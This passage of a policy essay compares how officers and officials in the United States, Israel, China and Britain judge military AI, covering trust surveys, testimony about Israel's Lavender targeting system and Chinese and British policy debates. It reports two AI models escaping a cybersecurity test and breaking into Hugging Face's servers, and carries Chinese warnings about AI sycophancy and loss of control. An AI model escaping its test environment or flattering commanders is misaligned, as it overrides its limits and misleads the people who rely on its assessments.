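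Cadets also changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when testing was described as unfinished. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system deserves more confidence. But in the experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check, as officers using a new targeting tool often must. The same month, Hegseth ordered cuts to the operational test office that left fewer people to check such claims.

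### Supporting a system they distrust

In a separate experiment, also at the war colleges in October 2023, Lushenko asked officers about support as well as trust (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four combined a level of decision (battlefield tactics or strategy for the war) with a type of oversight (human or machine). The fifth specified neither and served as a baseline.

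Officers disliked machine control of strategy most. Their trust in it was 18.8 per cent below the baseline and their support for it was 18.3 per cent below. When AI helped with strategy under human oversight, trust was still 10.5 per cent below the baseline.

Lushenko calls machine control of tactics "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs and humans carry out its decisions. Surprisingly, officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it, a gap Lushenko calls a "trust paradox".

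This is not necessarily a contradiction, because he defines trust as the belief that a system will reliably perform as expected. An officer can doubt that a drone will work and still want it if the alternative is to send a patrol. But the gap needs some explanation, and there are at least three possible ones.

Officers who believed the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so tended to trust the technology more. This is a correlation, and perhaps people who already like AI find the argument about rivals convincing. In his other experiment, Lushenko randomly varied which countries had the technology, and this had no clear effect on trust. A few officers felt less confident in a system if China had adopted it too, because China might also have learned how to defeat it.

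However, rivalry could increase officers' support for AI without increasing their trust in it. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed Finnish officers on their country's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, had roughly 10 to 15 years of service. They were asked to assume that the uses of AI described were legal and that other NATO members had approved similar ones. In autumn 2025, most opposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring, a marked change from 2023. Many said such limits would only give an adversary the advantage. The two surveys covered different classes, so the change does not show that individual officers changed their minds.

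American civilians react to rivals in much the same way when asked about support. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, 39 per cent supported developing AI weapons, but 53 per cent did if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Nobody seems to have tested that comparison on American officers in an experiment that measures support and trust separately.

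Obedience to policy is another possible explanation. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed why attitudes differ between generations. Lushenko said that military culture had taught senior officers "to support capabilities they don't trust", because their leaders describe AI as decisive. He had earlier pointed out that new Army and Navy plans for fighting wars are based on machine-directed tactics. The gap between support and trust therefore appeared in the use of AI that the services were promoting, as one would expect if officers were adopting an official view. But the services may have promoted it for the same reasons officers found it useful, and the experiment did not vary what leaders had said.

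Officers may also expect testing to fix the faults. Many of the Finnish officers said they could rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had been sufficiently tested, and some thought they might trust it in future but not yet. An officer with that view can support buying a system now but refuse to depend on it until it has been tested enough.

The three explanations could all be true of the same officer, but they have different implications for policy. If officers mainly fear China, they will probably still support a weapon after it does badly in a test. If they are counting on later tests, their support depends on those tests, and leaders who cite it while cutting testing staff are misreading it. A survey could distinguish these by telling half the respondents that the Pentagon has cancelled the remaining tests, then asking all of them whether to field the weapon.

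### How far to believe the answers

War college students are officers the services have picked for advancement, so surveys of them leave out people who left in frustration and the sergeants who operate much of the equipment. Lushenko describes his respondents as a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and they do not represent the American military. The experiment on nine features included only about 100 officers, so it could easily have missed small effects, including a modest effect of rivals adopting AI.

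The scenarios were also hypothetical. A cadet looking at a drawing for seven seconds feels some time pressure, but has not been awake for 30 hours and will not kill anyone by choosing badly. Fatigue and fear could make people either rely on the machine more or reject it.

Some respondents may have guarded their answers. Lushenko is an officer on the faculty of one of the colleges he surveyed, and at West Point the course director sent the invitations. But Lushenko removed identifying details from his data, and varying nine features at once makes it harder for respondents to guess which answer the researcher wants. If officers were still being careful, they would probably have overstated their enthusiasm, because the official position was enthusiastic, and actual distrust would be higher than the surveys show.

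None of these studies measured trust in a language model like those on GenAI.mil, and none described the system to respondents as favoured by a President or party. The closest result to a political effect is that officers who thought Congress should approve the military's use of AI trusted it somewhat more, but that finding is statistically weak and does not concern party. All the American surveys predate Hegseth's AI strategy and the Minab strike, so they cannot show how officers responded to either.

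The surveys also included no question about whether respondents would report a concern. The closest measure is the West Point cadets' refusal to follow bad advice, but they could refuse privately and without consequences, whereas an officer who reports a faulty system may be passed over at the next promotion board. Lushenko and colleagues discussed how to train soldiers to question an AI's commands, but did not measure whether soldiers would do so.

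A simple survey could test whether political praise for a tool makes officers less willing to report its faults. Researchers could show officers the imagery analyst's results, 60 false marks out of 200, and ask how serious the problem is and whether they would tell a supervisor, an inspector general or nobody. Half would also read that the Secretary of Defense had personally praised the tool. If both halves thought the problem equally serious but those who read about the praise were less willing to report it, the praise would have discouraged them from raising a concern they still held.

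## Dissent and official priorities in Israel, China and Britain

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham about AI systems they had used during the war in Gaza, whereas the officers in those surveys judged imaginary ones. Abraham published their accounts in *‘Lavender’* (2024), which appeared on April 3 in +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He identified the six only by letters.

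### What the six officers described

By their account, Lavender searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Engineers gave it the traits of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar traits, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Somebody had to choose the score at which a person became a target, and a lower threshold produced more targets and more mistakes. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

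About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent had links to militants. The army then let officers act on the lists. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. The true figure may be higher. An officer who had worked with the data scientists objected that they used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correctly identified.

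A person still approved each target. In the passage Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer said he normally spent "20 seconds" on this, just long enough to make sure the target was a man, and described people in his position as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check caught some errors, because the armed wings had no women and any woman on the list was therefore a mistake. But it could not catch the error when a man was listed because he shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone, and the officers said such mistakes happened.

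They also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Fortune (2024) noted that before the war the army had reserved this kind of targeting for senior operatives. According to The Conversation, another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Under these decisions about acceptable harm and timing, even a model that never misidentified anyone would have led to many civilian deaths.

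Not every officer wanted less automation. One trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

### The military's denial

In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and forbid strikes that would cause excessive civilian harm. Four days after the article appeared, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations (UPI, 2024).

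The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because a database can contain scores, and officers in a hurry can treat an unapproved list as an approved one. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, and other outside researchers tried to weigh the two accounts. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, pointed out that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. RUSI still thought the evidence suggested that the tools served speed more than accuracy.

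Other evidence supports parts of the testimony. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, a colonel who led data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that started from known Hamas members and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He added that people made the decisions. His description of the software makes it hard to accept, as worded, the denial that any such system existed. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed. The testimony about the 20-second check has less support, because it describes the habits of a few people, and other teams may have taken longer.

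### Which failures the army investigated

A second dispute inside Unit 8200 was about whether its enthusiasm for technology had left Israel exposed. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had written a book under a pen name about pairing people with machines, and in it he called human analysts a bottleneck in finding and approving targets. After Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, people familiar with the unit told The Washington Post that the drive for AI had weakened its older culture of warning, in which individual analysts could take a worry to senior commanders. The Post also reported that an internal audit had found that some of the unit's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. The military replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

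An analyst in the unit had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise matched a known plan to invade Israel. According to The New York Times, a colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The failure to act on her warning, which did not concern AI, became a national scandal. Sariel resigned in September 2024 over the unit's part in the failure. The army published inquiries into what had gone wrong in February 2025, but the government resisted an independent state commission.

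No official inquiry into Lavender seems to have become public. The complaints about Lavender and about the October 7 intelligence failure were both about trusting technology too much, but the first concerned people in Gaza and the second concerned Israelis whom the army had failed to protect. The government had promised to destroy Hamas, and an inquiry into Lavender would have questioned how it was doing so. Political alignment could plausibly explain the difference in official response, but so could the shock of October 7, which would have forced almost any government to examine the intelligence failure. The same coalition held office throughout, so its response can't be compared with another government's.

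The New York Times reported that in November 2023, while facing foreign criticism and needing to save ammunition, the army cut the number of civilians it would risk in some strikes. This is the one known tightening of the rules, and the testimony did not cause it, since it came five months before Abraham's article.

The six officers had good reason to stay anonymous. In 2014, 43 reservists of Unit 8200 signed a public letter refusing to take part in surveillance of Palestinians, and the army dismissed them. In August 2025 journalists including Abraham used leaks to report that the unit kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The following month Microsoft cut off some of the services, citing its terms of use. Like Anthropic, Microsoft enforced a usage policy against a military customer, but Microsoft could do so by disabling accounts.

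### What Chinese authors worry about

Chinese officers have published far more about the risks of military AI than Israeli officers have, although none of it resembles the Lavender testimony. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry staff wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

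The authors mainly worried that AI was not trustworthy enough for war. They complained that nobody could explain why a model gave a particular answer, that small changes in the input could fool it, and that it could not tell fighters from civilians. They feared friendly fire, civilian deaths and automation bias. One article warned against using algorithms that people cannot explain in nuclear command or early warning.

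China also has no recent combat data on which to train its models, because it has not fought a war for more than four decades. Exercises are less intense than battle, so a model trained on them may behave differently in combat. Experts at a naval academy added that some military records exist only on paper. Others noted that sensors struggle to distinguish warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters, which would matter a great deal in the Taiwan Strait.

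Bresnick acknowledges that some authors had no access to secret programmes, and he does not claim that any of them influenced policy. Because open criticism can damage a career in China, he also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the author thought it was lacking. That is reasonable, but it probably counts some ordinary research proposals as concerns. Self-interest can also lead people to raise concerns. For example, an officer of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, and concluded that the state should fund companies that make them.

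### How Party control shapes what officers can print

The PLA is the armed force of the Communist Party. The Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". A weapon that acts unpredictably is unreliable in any military, but in China it also violates this principle, so authors can present a technical warning about control as an expression of loyalty.

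One research team respected the principle by confining its AI commander to a laboratory. The South China Morning Post described the AI as having supreme authority over all branches of the PLA, but only in computer war games.

In August 2026, three writers in the PLA's official newspaper gave a typical warning of this kind. In China Military Online's *把握军事智能体建设规律*, an article on how to develop military AI agents, they named three risks: loss of control, unclear responsibility for killing, and dependence that erodes soldiers' skills. Hawley had feared the third for Patriot crews. They argued that more autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict, and asked for multiple safety valves, ethical red lines and a clear division of responsibility. But they discussed these risks only in the last part of an article about taking the lead in military change, and they thought that giving up on the technology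 out of fear would be even worse than ignoring its dangers.

PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argued in November that AI makes the battlefield more transparent but hides uncertainty inside every link of the chain of command. A month later, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) held that AI cannot replace human judgment because only people can weigh values and bear final responsibility. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reported a warning in the same newspaper that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. A commander who already prefers one plan may then receive an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives.

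Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for phrases about AI, command and Party control. The number of articles saying that a human commander keeps the final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that growth came from the newspaper's increased coverage of AI, as the number of articles mentioning the technology rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of these that affirmed human authority rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

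Lim's most useful finding is a gap in PLA Daily's coverage. He found no article that connected the purges of senior officers to false reports and false reports to bad military AI. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint operations. Only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career disciplinary official. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI tools that help commanders plan may learn from those reports. PLA Daily does discuss poor training data at length, as well as faked data, a term that appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

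Officers may not see the connection, but more likely they cannot publish it because it would blame Xi's own campaign. The leadership knows about false reporting, since its disciplinary rules of late 2025 forbid fabricated training results. The newspaper can publish warnings about machines that give generals flattering answers, but its editors would not approve an article about generals who flatter Xi.

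The missing discussion could matter in practice. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggested that leaders who distrust corrupt or disloyal officers might turn to AI for command. The software would have learned partly from those officers' reports. Lim acknowledged that this would be much less of a problem for systems that learn mainly from radar or satellite images.

A Chinese counterpart of the imagery analyst could therefore publish an article recommending more pictures of forest. But she could not name the unit whose detector had failed, or take the results to an opposition legislator, since China has none. The PLA does accept reports of wrongdoing, and in July 2023 its equipment department asked the public for tips about corrupt purchasing since 2017. That channel is better suited to a complaint that somebody rigged a test than to a complaint that a model performs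 badly when nobody has cheated.

### Loss of control in Party journals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The website of Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, published a commentary on who is to blame when AI escapes control, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026). The commentary treated loss of control as a real danger, called the incident proof that American policy paid too little attention to safety, and endorsed four proposals from a speech that Xi had just given.

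In November, Qing went further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and might threaten human survival. On military uses, the essay argued that faster command systems leave less time to decide, that an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict, and that existing law does not settle who is guilty when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage eleven days later, so the warning was not an editing mistake.

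The essay does not mention any Chinese weapon. It concludes that no country can manage these risks alone, supports the international AI organisation that China launched in Shanghai, and criticises unnamed countries for export controls. The fear may well be sincere, since the Hugging Face incident gave everyone a reason for it, but it also supports what China's diplomats already wanted. In July, a PLA theory article on China Military Online, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, similarly presented AI safety as a way to carry out Xi's speech. The speech cannot have created the concern, since many of the same worries appear in the articles of 2020 to 2022, but it probably made them safer to repeat.

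Published concerns and official policy match most closely on nuclear weapons. Yuan (2026) described Chinese discussion of the benefits and risks of combining AI with nuclear forces. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of China because it included no inspections and did not restrict other military uses of AI.

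Chinese officials also cite ethical concerns when criticising the United States. After reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to companies' models, the Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that this could weaken ethical limits and human accountability, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. Anthropic has made a similar argument, but a Chinese company would find it very hard to make that argument against the PLA, since Chinese law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

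### Britain's rules and its missing definition

Patriot's automation killed two British airmen in 2003, but Britain had no general policy on military AI until the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022. The paper set out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, but it said weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable. That phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

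An ethics advisory panel of academics, industry specialists and others had helped with the policy. A senior civil servant at the ministry chaired the panel, which could give advice but could not block a project.

A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons, spent most of 2023 hearing evidence on AI in weapons. Its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, found that the government's conduct had not lived up to the policy's title. The committee wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and more openness about the ethics panel's work.

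The Conservative government replied in February 2024, promising that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons, whatever AI the systems around them used. This is a narrower commitment than the ban. The government refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that one might acquire unintended meanings in international talks. That is a weak reason for having none at home, because the American directive has contained a definition since 2012 and the Pentagon has still kept a great deal of freedom. Without a definition, Parliament has more difficulty asking which British weapons are autonomous and who approved them.

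Labour won the election that July, so Britain, unlike Israel and China, allows a comparison between governments. In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, the rulebook that turns the 2022 principles into instructions. Unlike the Pentagon's voluntary toolkit, it binds everyone in British defence who develops or uses AI. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Teams must assess ethical risks from the start, test systems throughout their lives, and refer the most serious risks to senior officials or ministers. Officials had prepared much of this under the Conservatives, and the new government carried on with it. The responsible officer still works for the organisation that wants the system, which is a weakness.

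Labour put more emphasis on speed. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made AI and autonomy an immediate priority, and the government planned to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" linking sensors to weapons by 2027. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for planning and targeting. The rules in JSP 936 apply to such systems, but the two-year deadline leaves less time to follow them. The ministry does not publish its ethical risk assessments.

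Another parliamentary complaint fitted these plans better. In January 2025 a House of Commons Defence Committee report found that the ministry talked about AI more than it used it. Within five months the review answered that concern with money and deadlines, while the request for a definition seems to have made no progress under either party. Russia's war in Ukraine, where drones and software have been changing how armies fight, could explain the difference even if party politics played no part.

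### Public criticism in Britain

No ethics panel member or serving official seems to have resigned publicly over the safety of British military AI. The nearest case is Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who served on the panel. In 2022 she and Alexander Blanchard published a comparison of official definitions of autonomous weapons. Britain's earlier definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", and they argued that this requirement was so demanding that it would exclude the weapons people worry about. Taddeo also gave evidence to the Lords committee. She suffered no known penalty, and the government continued without a definition.

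Taddeo could criticise the policy publicly because she held a university post and was discussing published documents. A serving officer who wanted to disclose test results would have less legal protection. Britain's main whistleblowing law does not cover members of the armed forces, and the Official Secrets Act allows no public interest defence for leaks. The Armed Forces Commissioner, created by a 2025 law, can investigate welfare matters affecting service personnel and their families, but these would not ordinarily include a targeting model's error rate. Most concerns on the public record in Britain therefore come from people who have never used the systems.

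### Three unequal kinds of evidence

| | Israel | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised concerns | Six intelligence officers | Officers, engineers and academics | Academics, campaigners and members of Parliament |
| Channel | Anonymous interviews | Journals and Party newspapers | Committee evidence and published research |
| Main concern | Hasty approval and accepted civilian deaths | Unreliable AI and loss of control | Vague limits and weak scrutiny |
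| What officials took up | The missed warnings before October 7 | Human command and global AI governance | Compulsory internal rules and faster adoption |
| What they left aside | A public inquiry into Lavender | The effect of purges on data | A definition of autonomous weapons |

The number of public warnings is a poor measure of how worried each country's armed forces were. One Chinese newspaper printed 153 statements about human authority in a year, while only six Israelis spoke about Lavender. But each Chinese statement had official permission, so the number mainly shows what the Party was willing to have repeated. What the statements leave out is informative for the same reason.

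The Israeli testimony deals most directly with actual strikes and includes figures that the military did not want to release, but it is also the hardest to check. It comes from six people who volunteered to speak to one journalist, who decided what to publish. Officers who examined targets carefully had less reason to contact him. The testimony deserves considerable confidence where separate reporting supports it, as with the limit of 20 civilians, but the 10 per cent error rate rests only on the officers' word.

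British evidence is the easiest to test, because witnesses give their names and opponents can answer them. But ministers decide what the witnesses know, and the Lords committee could examine a policy's wording much more easily than a weapon's performance. The lack of a British Lavender scandal may mean that British practice is better, that Britain has not fought a comparable war with such tools, or that no insider has spoken publicly.

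All three armed forces maintain that a person makes the final decision. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds considering a name still met that description. As with Maven, outsiders cannot tell how many of the proposed targets officers reject.
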